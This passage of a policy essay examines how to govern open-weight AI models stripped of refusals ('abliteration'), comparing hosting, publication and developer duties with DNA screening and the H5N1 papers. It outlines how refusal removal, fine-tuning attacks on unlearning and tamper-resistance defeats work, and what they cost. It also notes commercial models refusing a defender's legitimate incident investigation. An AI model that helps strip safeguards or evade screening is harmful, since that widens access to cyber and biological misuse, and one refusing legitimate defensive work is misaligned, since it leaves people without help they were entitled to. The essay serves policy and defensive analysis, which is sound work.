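The software has improved since then. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening programs often missed them. Even after updates, the programs missed about 3% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a harder test. The team cut the DNA sequences for redesigned proteins into short pieces and ran them through four updated programs. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 bases, and the other two did better after further upgrades.

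These later results are encouraging about the software, but the 2023 test covered whole businesses. A supplier can have a good program and still run an old version, set it too loosely or ignore its warnings. Esvelt also notes that someone could divide an order into short pieces and buy them from different companies, so that no company would see the whole order.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets goals for 2030 that indicate how far the industry has to go. The goals are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Another goal is to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers might let an order through, because someone who wants dangerous DNA needs only one careless supplier. A criminal who has to guess risks being reported to the police with every attempt.

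### Who supplies the modifiers

People who modify AI models or use modified ones rely on four kinds of supplier, and each kind can see different aspects of what its customers are doing.

| Supplier | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting platform | The model file, its description, the uploader's account | Uploads, downloads, a place in search results | Copies people already have |
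| Code repository | Programs that remove safeguards | Storage for the program | Copies, and whatever people make with it |
| Service that runs models | Every request and answer, payment details | A single request or a whole customer | People with their own hardware |
| Computing provider | Payment details, number of chips, hours of use | The rental | Usually, what the customer runs |

The service that runs models most resembles a DNA supplier. Abliteration, the Palo Alto start-up, runs its stripped GLM-5.3 itself and sells access rather than letting customers download the model, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). It could therefore carry out all four stages of DNA screening by identifying customers, checking requests automatically, passing suspicious ones to a specialist and refusing the worst. A law requiring this would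 still let the company serve security testers, who can say who they are and whose network they are testing.

Computing providers know who is paying but seldom look at what runs on their machines, because privacy is part of what customers pay for. Safeguard removal also uses too little computing power to stand out among other jobs. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) reports the same difficulty with AI models for biology. Training one popular protein model took four weeks on eight chips, cost about $10,000, and used less than a hundredth of the computing power that triggered reporting under a US order at the time. Identity checks would be more useful than a computing threshold. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but it does not appear to have finalized the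 rule. Records from these checks would mostly help investigators after an attack.

Code repositories store the programs that automate safeguard removal. GitHub, the largest, allows code for research into software flaws and malware, and assumes that people who post it mean well. In rare cases of widespread abuse, it restricts access, usually by requiring a login, and lets the owner appeal. It is stricter about AI tools meant for producing child sexual abuse material, extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent, and it considers how a project is marketed. A general program for removing refusals makes all of this material easier to produce, but is not designed for that purpose.

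### Hugging Face's rules and one removal

Hugging Face has rules that could apply to many stripped models. Its content policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content intended to generate malicious code. The company can remove a model or close the account that posted it. Under another clause, users must take steps before uploading a model to minimise the risk that it could produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Someone who has deliberately removed every refusal has arguably done the reverse. However, ConductAtlas labels that duty as applying to Australian users, so it may not bind anyone else.

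Hugging Face also has milder options. If users flag a model as high-risk, the company may make it less visible, ask the owner to make it private, or gate access to it. Anyone can report a model, and the report opens a public discussion on the model's page.

A gate sounds like the customer check in DNA screening but is much weaker. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that the model's author normally switches it on, and users must then share their username and email address with the author before they can download the files. Approval is automatic by default, so anyone with an email address gets in. When the author is the person who removed the safeguards, the gate mainly gives that person users' contact details.

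In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as abliterated for offensive cyber work. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 behind a gate. In the account holder's own tests, that version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The account also had an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, a newer Chinese model.

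Hugging Face may have objected more to the advertising than to the model's abilities, since the surviving version presumably has much the same abilities. But it did not apply that rule consistently. Stokel-Walker found a GLM-5.3 version from another account that was advertised as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and whose makers said they had tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others up.

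On 3 September, a month before the removal, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and said Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety and its evaluation of models. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run open models, so it has little commercial reason to remove popular ones. But Nvidia needs export licences from the US government, which makes it easier for officials to influence than an independent start-up.

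Better enforcement is technically possible. The security company Protect AI already scans models on the platform for code that could harm a user's computer, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Testing whether models still refuse harmful requests would take more computing, because someone has to run each model, and the platform holds more than three million. But the host could limit the test to versions of the few base models that evaluators consider dangerous. It could identify many of these versions by comparing their weights with the base model's, even if the uploader gave them bland names.

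### What removing the largest accounts could achieve

Twenty accounts supplied 85.8% of the downloads in the collection of uncensored models behind *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, and five of them supplied 60.6%. If Hugging Face closed those twenty accounts and nobody reacted, future downloads might fall by about 86%. People would react, though, and the lasting reduction would be roughly

share of downloads removed × (1 − share that returns elsewhere).

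Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people gives some idea of how many deleted models reappear on other hosts. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had copied over 5,000 of them, about a tenth, to Hugging Face. Those copied models probably accounted for more than a tenth of downloads, because people tend to save popular models first. Other copies may exist elsewhere that nobody has counted.

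| Share of lost downloads that returns | Reduction after removing 5 accounts | Reduction after removing 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 86% |
| 10% | 55% | 77% |
| 50% | 30% | 43% |
| 80% | 12% | 17% |

No one knows the true figure for a stripped language model, but the lower rows seem more likely than the upper ones if the platform acts once and then stops checking. Civitai's users began to organise an archive as soon as the company hinted at new rules, before it announced the ban. Hundreds of people joined in, and because the copies had uninformative names on Hugging Face, they built a separate index to help others find them. People who modify language models have had plenty of warning too, and Weidmann's efforts to keep his program available show that some are preparing.

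These percentages don't include the copies people already have, which no platform can delete. Anyone who can run Weidmann's program can also replace a missing small model in minutes.

Taking a model down from a public site would therefore deter mainly casual users. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everyone on a public site. Casual users may include impulsive teenagers as well as curious adults, so deterring them could prevent some harm, though it would not stop an organised group.

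### Why hosts matter more for large models

Suppliers lose control of a small model once someone has downloaded it. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 4 gigabytes. It downloads in under six minutes on a 100-megabit connection and runs on a gaming computer. More than half the models in Sokhansanj's collection came in a file format designed for home hardware.

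GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they fill about 753 gigabytes, which would take nearly 17 hours to download on the same connection. The German site KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running the model, which requires compressing it heavily, to little more than two bits per parameter. A good gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. A few expensive desktop computers have enough memory for the compressed version, but most people would have to rent machines or pay a service to run the model for them.

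Larger models are also harder to share unofficially. A four-terabyte disk holds a thousand copies of the small model but only five of GLM-5.3. A volunteer who paid five cents a gigabyte for outgoing data would spend 20 cents on each download of the small model and about $38 on each download of the large one. Users can share the cost by sending pieces of the file to one another, but slow, incomplete downloads will put off many of them.

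Someone who wants to use GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed may depend on a host for the file and on another company for the hardware, and either could refuse. This is the closest parallel in AI to a biologist who depends on a supplier for DNA. Control is also most valuable for models this large, because the largest open models are generally the most capable.

The original model remains a weak point because anyone with a copy, a few thousand dollars and some skill can strip its safeguards again. Hugging Face had recorded 442,064 downloads of the unmodified GLM-5.3 by early September. If the host deletes every stripped version, people lose access to a free, finished product but can still make another. As hardware gets cheaper, control through hosts may give defenders only a year or two for each generation of models, which is still useful if they use that time to fix the flaws that the models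 can find.

### Who decides, and where the models go next

If most users of stripped models are harmless, a platform that deletes those models is limiting what adults may read and ask, even though no court or legislature has decided that it should. Hugging Face could do this under its policy, which allows it to moderate content beyond the categories listed. ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets out no criteria or procedure for such decisions.

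DNA suppliers also refuse customers, but they increasingly follow definitions that public officials have written. Hosts could do the same if a legislature defined dangerous models and evaluators identified them. The platform would then only have to find the versions with safeguards removed. EU law already requires hosts to explain removals to users, and Hugging Face users can take a dispute to a certified outside body. The unexplained removal in October shows why uploaders elsewhere need similar rights. If the platform suspended downloads while it considered an appeal, the uploader would get a hearing and others would have less time to make copies.

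Platforms could also remove too much, and excessive caution has already hindered Hugging Face itself. When its staff investigated an AI-driven break-in to its systems in July 2026, they first tried leading commercial models, without success (Boudier, *Be Ready Before the Attack*, 2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that those models' safeguards blocked the request and that the company turned to GLM-5.2. It used the original version, so the case supports open models more than stripped ones, though another defender might find that the original also refuses.

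Deleting every model with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in its name would make this problem worse, because it would remove thousands of weak models, including some that people use only for fiction. Modifiers could also evade the rule by giving their models generic names, as Civitai's former users did.

The most serious practical objection is that modifiers could move to a host in a country that does not object, where investigators would see less and users might also pick up malicious software. Yet Civitai's users moved their models to Hugging Face, a larger and more respectable platform, because it accepted them. Sokhansanj found that the current alternatives to Hugging Face for language models are much less widely used, and that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, the main Chinese platform. If the few large hosts applied the same rules and shared the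 digital fingerprints of files they had removed, modifiers would have to use sites that casual users seldom visit. The hosts would still need to test new uploads, because fingerprints catch only exact copies and changing a single number in a file produces a new fingerprint.

American rules for DNA suppliers may spread abroad because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories. Volunteers who host free copies of a model with its safeguards removed have no such customers to lose. Governments could put far more pressure on a company that sells access to a large model of this kind, because it has customers to lose and must rent or buy many chips.

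## Control over publication of methods and tools

A hosting platform can delete a model stripped of its safeguards, but anyone who knows how to make one can replace it. Much of that knowledge came from published research, so journals and conferences are one place to try to control it. A US advisory board tried this in biology in 2011, when it asked two journals to leave out parts of papers they planned to publish.

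### The bird flu papers

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran the two NIH-funded projects on H5N1 influenza. Each group had made a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted it to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

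The Rotterdam work had already received a good deal of oversight. In *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015), the Dutch biosecurity specialist Koos van der Bruggen recalls that the laboratory followed both American and Dutch rules and upgraded its containment for the project. Fouchier had also sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. But the rules mostly concerned the laboratory, and few people had thought about what the group could publish if it succeeded.

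US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to read both manuscripts. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals remove details that would let someone repeat the experiments, and that the government find a way to give those details to researchers with a legitimate need. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board worried mainly about deliberate misuse and less about accidents in laboratories that tried to copy the work.

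Fouchier wanted to publish everything. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, he argued that countries with infected birds needed to know which mutations to look for so that they could act aggressively if they found them. He also thought terrorists had much easier options than modifying bird flu.

The NSABB could only advise. According to the National Academies, NIH director Francis Collins told the board, on lawyers' advice, that it had no authority to redact manuscripts. There was also no system for sharing the missing details. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, participants said it would be impossible in practice to send the details to scientists around the world and keep them confidential. Some added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. Critics complained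 that influenza virologists had dominated the meeting.

Meanwhile Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause, and it lasted a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

In March 2012, after both groups had revised their papers and supplied more information, the NSABB reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. In April the government rewrote the NSABB's charter and removed the task of reviewing particular experiments. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

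### An export licence for a manuscript

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper, but their only legal tool was export control. European Union rules require a licence to send certain sensitive technology abroad, and the officials treated submission to an American journal as an export. If Fouchier had published without a licence, he might have faced up to six years in prison. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

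Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the licence requirement in court as a matter of principle. The EU rules exempt fundamental research. Fouchier described his work as fundamental, although at other times he had said it was aimed at preventing bird flu or finding vaccines. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling because Erasmus already had its licence and therefore had no case. It did not decide whether the government had been entitled to demand one. That August van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, still described the legal basis as unclear.

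Unlike the NSABB, the Dutch government had the power to refuse, because it could have denied Fouchier an export licence. But export control is poorly suited to publication. A paper in a Dutch journal might not need a licence, even though people anywhere could read it online within minutes. Fouchier had also described his first results in Malta before any official asked him to apply for a licence.

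American export law leaves a larger gap. Under the main US regulations on dual-use exports, researchers can generally free their unrestricted results from control by making them public, however sensitive the content, according to lawyers who advised the National Academies. The US Commerce Department took the same approach to AI in January 2025, when it announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. In May, it said it would withdraw the rule. Even if the rule had survived, it would have exempted anyone who publicly posted an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

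### Why editors come too late

By the time an editor sees a manuscript, the experiment is over and several people know how to repeat it. The editor can slow or limit the spread of that knowledge, but only if the authors have not already given a talk or posted a draft. Van der Bruggen therefore wanted scientists to consider possible misuse when they apply for funding and throughout the work, because results can surprise them, as Fouchier's surprised his own group. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent commission to advise such scientists, but the Dutch government rejected the idea in 2014.

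Journals have rarely held anything back since then. In 2012 *Nature*'s editors adopted a general policy of not redacting key findings or sending them only to selected readers. Their editor-in-chief, Philip Campbell, told the National Academies that redaction would stop other scientists from checking a result or building on it. *Nature* sought technical assessments of six worrying papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none because of the risk. The 2012 policy on dual-use research let funding agencies ask scientists to redact papers voluntarily, but by June 2017 no agency had reported making such a request.

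This record could mean that few papers were dangerous enough to hold back, or that editors cannot recognise the dangerous ones. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, thought it unfair to expect journals to screen for misuse, because editors and reviewers lack the training. He wanted funders to identify risky projects at the start.

The July 2026 policy mostly follows that advice. Because the U.S. Government counts an "information hazard" among the harms that can make a project too dangerous to fund, officials should think about the eventual paper before anyone does the experiment. The 24-hour reporting rule should also alert them to a surprise like Fouchier's well before anyone writes a manuscript. But the policy works through grants and has little control over journals, so an editor who receives a privately funded paper like the one on horsepox still has to decide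 alone whether to publish it.

### From a paper to a program

People were sharing language models without refusals before abliteration was known. According to *what does abliteration actually cost*, Eric Hartford released one in 2023 after training it on examples with the refusals removed. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues reported that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, and that models refused much less often when that part was removed.

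Arditi's group described the result in an online post in April 2024, released a full paper with code in June, and presented it that December at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Before the conference, one programmer had packaged the finding as a software library and another had written a guide. Weidmann later built the program that automates the whole process. By July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as lacking safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker.

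Arditi told Stokel-Walker in November 2026 that he felt "a bit torn" about the result. Weidmann is not ambivalent, and says that abliteration merely "turns a model into an answering machine".

It is hard to say how much the paper itself contributed. Hartford's model shows that determined people already had a method, and the supply of stripped models would surely have grown as open models improved, even without Arditi's group. But the new method was cheaper and simple enough for others to automate. If the group had published the finding and withheld its code, a competent programmer could probably have written the code independently, much as participants in the World Health Organization meeting expected virologists to work out withheld details.

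### For and against publishing

The first argument for openness is that published research on removal corrects the mistaken belief that trained-in refusals will survive a model's release. People who hold that belief may release a model they would otherwise withhold or filter more carefully. Publication also gives evaluators a way to find out what a model will do in the worst case, which is how Anthropic came to test an abliterated GLM-5.3. Other researchers can repeat a published experiment and find its errors. Keeping a result secret would not protect anyone from criminals who discovered the same thing themselves.

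Security researchers often make a similar argument about software flaws, but they usually tell the software's maker first and publish after an agreed delay, commonly 90 days, so that the maker has time to fix the flaw. A delay would help less with an open-weight model, because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. A researcher who finds a new way to remove safeguards could still warn developers who are about to release a model, though the warning would be more useful if those developers had a reliable defence to add.

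The case for restraint in publishing is strongest for tools, because a program with simple instructions helps anyone who can install it, while a paper on removing safeguards helps those who can understand it and write the software themselves. Such a program is somewhat convenient for evaluators, but most of them could manage without it.

| What someone publishes | What a user still needs | Main benefit to defenders |
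|---|---|---|
| A finding | The skill to turn it into software, a model and a computer | Warns developers that safeguards are weak |
| Research code | Some programming skill, a model and a computer | Lets others check the finding |
| An automated tool | A model and a computer that can process it | Makes it quicker to test many models |
| A finished model | A computer that can run it, or a service that will | Saves testers from removing the safeguards themselves |

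The finished model probably adds the most risk. Sokhansanj's counts of accounts and downloads suggest that far more people use uncensored models than make them. One skilled person can supply everyone else, with or without an automated tool. The risk is greatest for the first uncensored version of a highly capable model, because making it costs thousands of dollars and a criminal could otherwise get it only by finding or hiring an expert.

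An automated tool comes second, but it would become more important if hosting platforms consistently deleted finished models, because people who had relied on downloads would then need it to remove safeguards themselves. The tool also works on future models, while a finished model becomes less dangerous relative to the alternatives as better ones appear. A platform that bans stripped models of a dangerous kind should therefore expect pressure to restrict the tools as well. In the United States, restricting them would raise the same free-speech questions that DeCSS did.

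Published findings help attackers the least and defenders the most. An editor or funder who wanted to limit publication could reasonably allow papers but ask researchers not to post a polished tool or the altered weights of a powerful model.

### What AI conferences and journals ask

AI conferences already ask authors about misuse but don't press them hard. NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without a completed checklist. On the 2025 checklist, authors state what safeguards they have put in place if they are releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and whether they discuss possible harm to society. They may answer "no" if they give a reason. A group that publishes a removal method but no model could mark the safeguards question as not applicable. Reviewers can also refer a paper to separate ethics reviewers.

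The International Conference on Machine Learning requires a statement about a paper's wider impact, but supplies a stock sentence for authors who see nothing they need to highlight. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* encourages a similar statement but generally doesn't require one. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, has required authors to discuss ethics since 2025. It also expects them to share their code and data unless they can justify keeping them private, which pushes researchers towards the option in the second row of the table.

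These rules may make authors think, and ethics reviewers can catch a careless release. But the rules come at least as late as the review of the bird flu papers did. Computer scientists commonly post a paper online before or during review, as Arditi's group did, so rejection by a conference would mainly deprive them of credit. The rules also don't reach most modifiers, who never submit anything to a conference.

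### Tiered access to pathogen data

The NSABB's idea of giving sensitive details only to approved researchers failed in 2012 partly because nobody had built a way to do it. Bloomfield and colleagues have since proposed one for new data that could teach AI models to design dangerous viruses. Their proposal has five levels, which are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on such data at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar.

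| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the levels below; covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts, survive or escape detection |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause illness, or resist immunity and treatment |
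| 4 | What would make a potential human pandemic virus worse than its natural forms |

The mutations in the bird flu papers would probably have belonged on level 4.

In 2012, each approved researcher would have received a copy of the missing details and could have leaked it. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the most sensitive data in "trusted research environments", where scientists send their software to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records. If scientists trained an AI model on the most hazardous data, they would have to leave its weights inside the environment too. The restrictions would lapse for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when rapid sharing matters most.

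This design addresses the worry about confidentiality but does not settle who should get access, a question Campbell raised about redacted papers. It also depends on Bloomfield and colleagues' expectation, which may prove wrong, that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do, not just their genetic sequences, to acquire the most dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn enough that way.

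Data controls would directly affect modifiers who, like the Evo 2 testers, want to add biology that a developer left out. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the necessary data would make it safer to release such models openly. But the controls would cover only new data, and much viral sequence data is already public. They also would not help with a model that learned the dangerous material before release and merely refuses to discuss it.

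A similar environment could hold the first version of a powerful model with its safeguards removed. Approved researchers would submit tests and receive scores, so nobody would need another copy of the weights. The environment could not contain the removal technique, because a researcher can remember it after reading a paper once.

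## Placing the duty on the original developer

Outsiders normally cannot modify a model freely until its developer publishes the weights. Before then, one identifiable company holds the model, can test it for as long as it likes, and can decide not to release it. Some governments and researchers therefore want developers to make sure before release that a model would not be too dangerous if someone removed the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Biologists took a similar approach in the 1970s by using bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory.

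### Bacteria that died outside the laboratory

Most early gene-splicing experiments used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Biologists worried that an engineered strain might colonise a laboratory worker and spread to other people. In response, NIH's 1976 guidelines set levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) for the room and its equipment, and levels of biological containment (EK1 to EK3) for the bacterium.

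EK1 meant K-12, the standard laboratory strain, which already survives poorly in the gut. For EK2, scientists had to show that no more than one cell in 100 million would maintain the foreign DNA under natural conditions. EK3 required animal tests to confirm this.

Roy Curtiss and colleagues at the University of Alabama in Birmingham built the first EK2 strain and named it χ1776 for the American bicentennial. It could not make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall that is scarce in the human gut, so it burst if it grew without a supply. It also needed an outside source of one of DNA's building blocks, and bile killed it. Scientists kept it alive by adding the missing nutrients to its broth. Some of Curtiss's changes deleted whole stretches of DNA, because a bacterium can reverse a small mutation by chance but can't recreate a missing gene.

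NIH always combined weakened bacteria with physical containment. An experiment with random fragments of mouse DNA, for example, needed both an EK2 host and a P3 laboratory. The strictest rules did not last long. χ1776 grew slowly and researchers found it awkward to use. In 1977 specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that even ordinary K-12 was very unlikely to start an epidemic, and NIH soon began to relax the requirements. Its current guidelines still recognise weakened hosts that meet the one-in-100-million standard.

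Curtiss's strain protected people against accidents. A competent geneticist could have put the missing genes back, but had no reason to. An AI developer has to assume that somebody will try to restore whatever it leaves out, which is a much harder standard to meet.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The closest AI equivalent to a deleted gene is a gap in the model's knowledge. If the developer removes dangerous documents before pretraining, someone who later suppresses the model's refusals will get much less dangerous information from it.

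In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of training data in two stages. A list of terms flagged suspicious documents, and a small language model then classified them in context. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and one without it. According to *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policymakers, the filtered models did little better than chance on questions about biological risks but kept their general abilities. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power used for training.

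The team then did what an outside modifier might do and trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filtering had removed, over as many as 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights). The models still scored well below the unfiltered one on the biological questions. Refusal training, by comparison, can fail after further training on a few dozen examples.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. χ1776 had the same weakness, since it grew well when someone added the missing nutrient to its broth. The team added a second defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful text. This helped, but no defence they tested withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

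Those models were less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, and the results are now more than a year old. In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues concluded that filtering creates lasting gaps when it removes most of a scientific or engineering field, but works less well on narrow scientific topics and on simple tendencies such as toxicity. They could not say whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need more thorough filtering, or whether they could work out dangerous facts from harmless documents. They also found it hard to compare results because developers often don't report how much data they removed.

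Filtering also has drawbacks that the 1% figure doesn't include. The *Deep Ignorance* filter discarded many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, which could make a model worse at ordinary biology. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, when fixing it could mean training the model again.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model, after removing cyberattack material from its training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed less than a fifth of the new model's improvement over it.

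That result is disappointing but not surprising, because hacking depends heavily on understanding how software works and where it breaks, which a model also learns from ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues had already questioned whether filtering could separate offensive hacking from defensive security work. Biology may be easier to filter, because a model can be useful to nearly everyone without knowing how to make a virus more transmissible. Moonshot's figures don't show how quickly further training on cyberattack material would restore the missing ability.

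### What it costs to undo a defence

Developers who can't remove dangerous material from the training data may try to remove the knowledge from the trained model, a process called unlearning. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Unlearning seems to leave much of the knowledge in place and make it harder to reach.

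Tamper-resistant training is a more ambitious approach in which the developer repeatedly simulates a modifier's fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights to make it less effective. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported that one such method, TAR, could withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attack, sometimes only to the random order of the training examples, could defeat it. A modifier can try attacks that the defence's designers did not test.

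Researchers measure a model's resistance to tampering by the effort needed to overcome it, because nobody expects a model to be impossible to change. They usually count examples, tokens or training steps, which can make a defence sound stronger than it is. The EU's formula for computing power, FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, can be used to make a rough estimate of the cost in dollars. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸), or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its top speed could do that in about seven hours. At the $2 an hour implied by Anthropic's costs for abliterating GLM-5.3, it would cost about $14.

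| Model size (parameters) | FLOP for 300 million tokens | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 7 | $14 |
| 69 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 69 | $140 |
| 690 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 690 | $1,400 |

These figures are idealised, and a real attack would run less efficiently. The first row gives the price of an attack that failed to restore the model fully, so a successful one would cost more. The modifier would also need to find suitable documents, which could take longer than the training. Even if an attack ran at a tenth of this efficiency, the strongest published defence for a small model would have withstood only about $140 of computing.

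The lower rows assume that a larger model needs the same number of tokens. Larger models often learn more from each token, in which case the cost would rise more slowly than the model's size. Hardware costs are also falling, by about 30% a year according to an estimate Gomes cites, which would bring $1,400 down to about $480 in three years even without a better attack.

The amount any defence can cost a modifier is also limited, because nobody will pay more to restore an ability than to train a similar model from scratch. By the same calculation, training the *Deep Ignorance* model took about $25,000 of computing. The true limit is probably lower, since a modifier doesn't need most of what the model learned. The limit would be far higher for a model of GLM-5.3's size, so tamper resistance has the most room to improve in the models that matter most.

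Only one person has to pay to remove a model's safeguards, because everyone else can download the modified version. A defence that costs $10,000 to break would deter most individuals, but not a well-funded group that wanted to share the model. Resistance to removal is therefore best treated as a delay that gives defenders time to fix software flaws or DNA suppliers time to improve their screening.

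### Testing a model without its safeguards

A developer can remove a model's safeguards itself, measure the worst the model can do, and publish the weights only if that is acceptable. It then does not have to predict how long the safeguards would last after release.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), is the best-known example. Eric Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as dangerous as they could. For biology, they rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security challenges by writing and running code.

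The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI published the original model's weights in August 2025, partly because of these results.

This test was much more demanding than counting refusals. OpenAI had expertise and training systems that few attackers could match, so its result was probably close to the worst anyone could have done with the model at the time. That may change, because modifiers can now work on the same weights with better search tools and with AI agents that do much of the engineering. Comparing new models with existing open ones also allows each release to be slightly more dangerous than the last, which is the cumulative problem Bengio and colleagues warn about.

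OpenAI also chose the threshold, ran the test and decided whether the model had passed. An outside evaluator would need the weights with safeguards removed, or at least supervised access to them, and enough time to attempt its own modifications. A good test would include abliteration, further training on dangerous material, and access to documents and tools, because each can expose something the others miss.

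Such tests need not be expensive. Anthropic spent about $4,400 abliterating GLM-5.3 after its release. Z.ai could have done the same before release for a tiny fraction of the model's training cost, though properly testing the abliterated model's capabilities would have cost more.

If the result is uncertain, the developer can release the model in stages. Casper and colleagues suggest giving users partial access first, so the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls the weights. A company might run the model on its own servers for three months, let security researchers use it to find and fix software flaws, and then decide whether to release the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose a similar system in which a model's openness depends on how safe its developer can show it to be. A company that voluntarily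 withholds a model it judges too dangerous achieves little if a competitor publishes a comparable one with hardly any testing, which they note can happen.

### Duties in Europe

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is the most detailed official guidance on this problem. Companies can sign it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and does not forbid publishing weights.

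Signatories to the code promise safeguards that resist attacks, including fine-tuning, well enough for the way they plan to release the model. The code lists filtering training data and staging access as possible measures. Under the code, companies should also let independent evaluators test the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. A developer that planned to publish its model's weights would struggle to meet these terms if it tested only how often the finished model refused requests.

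The code is weaker on what happens after a model is released. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor in use, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. None of these measures would stop someone from removing the safeguards after release.

A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the AI Act. The European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a provider can't recall weights it has already published. France's Mistral AI signed the code, Meta refused, and the first list of signatories in August 2025 included no Chinese developer.

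### The US framework and the bills in Congress

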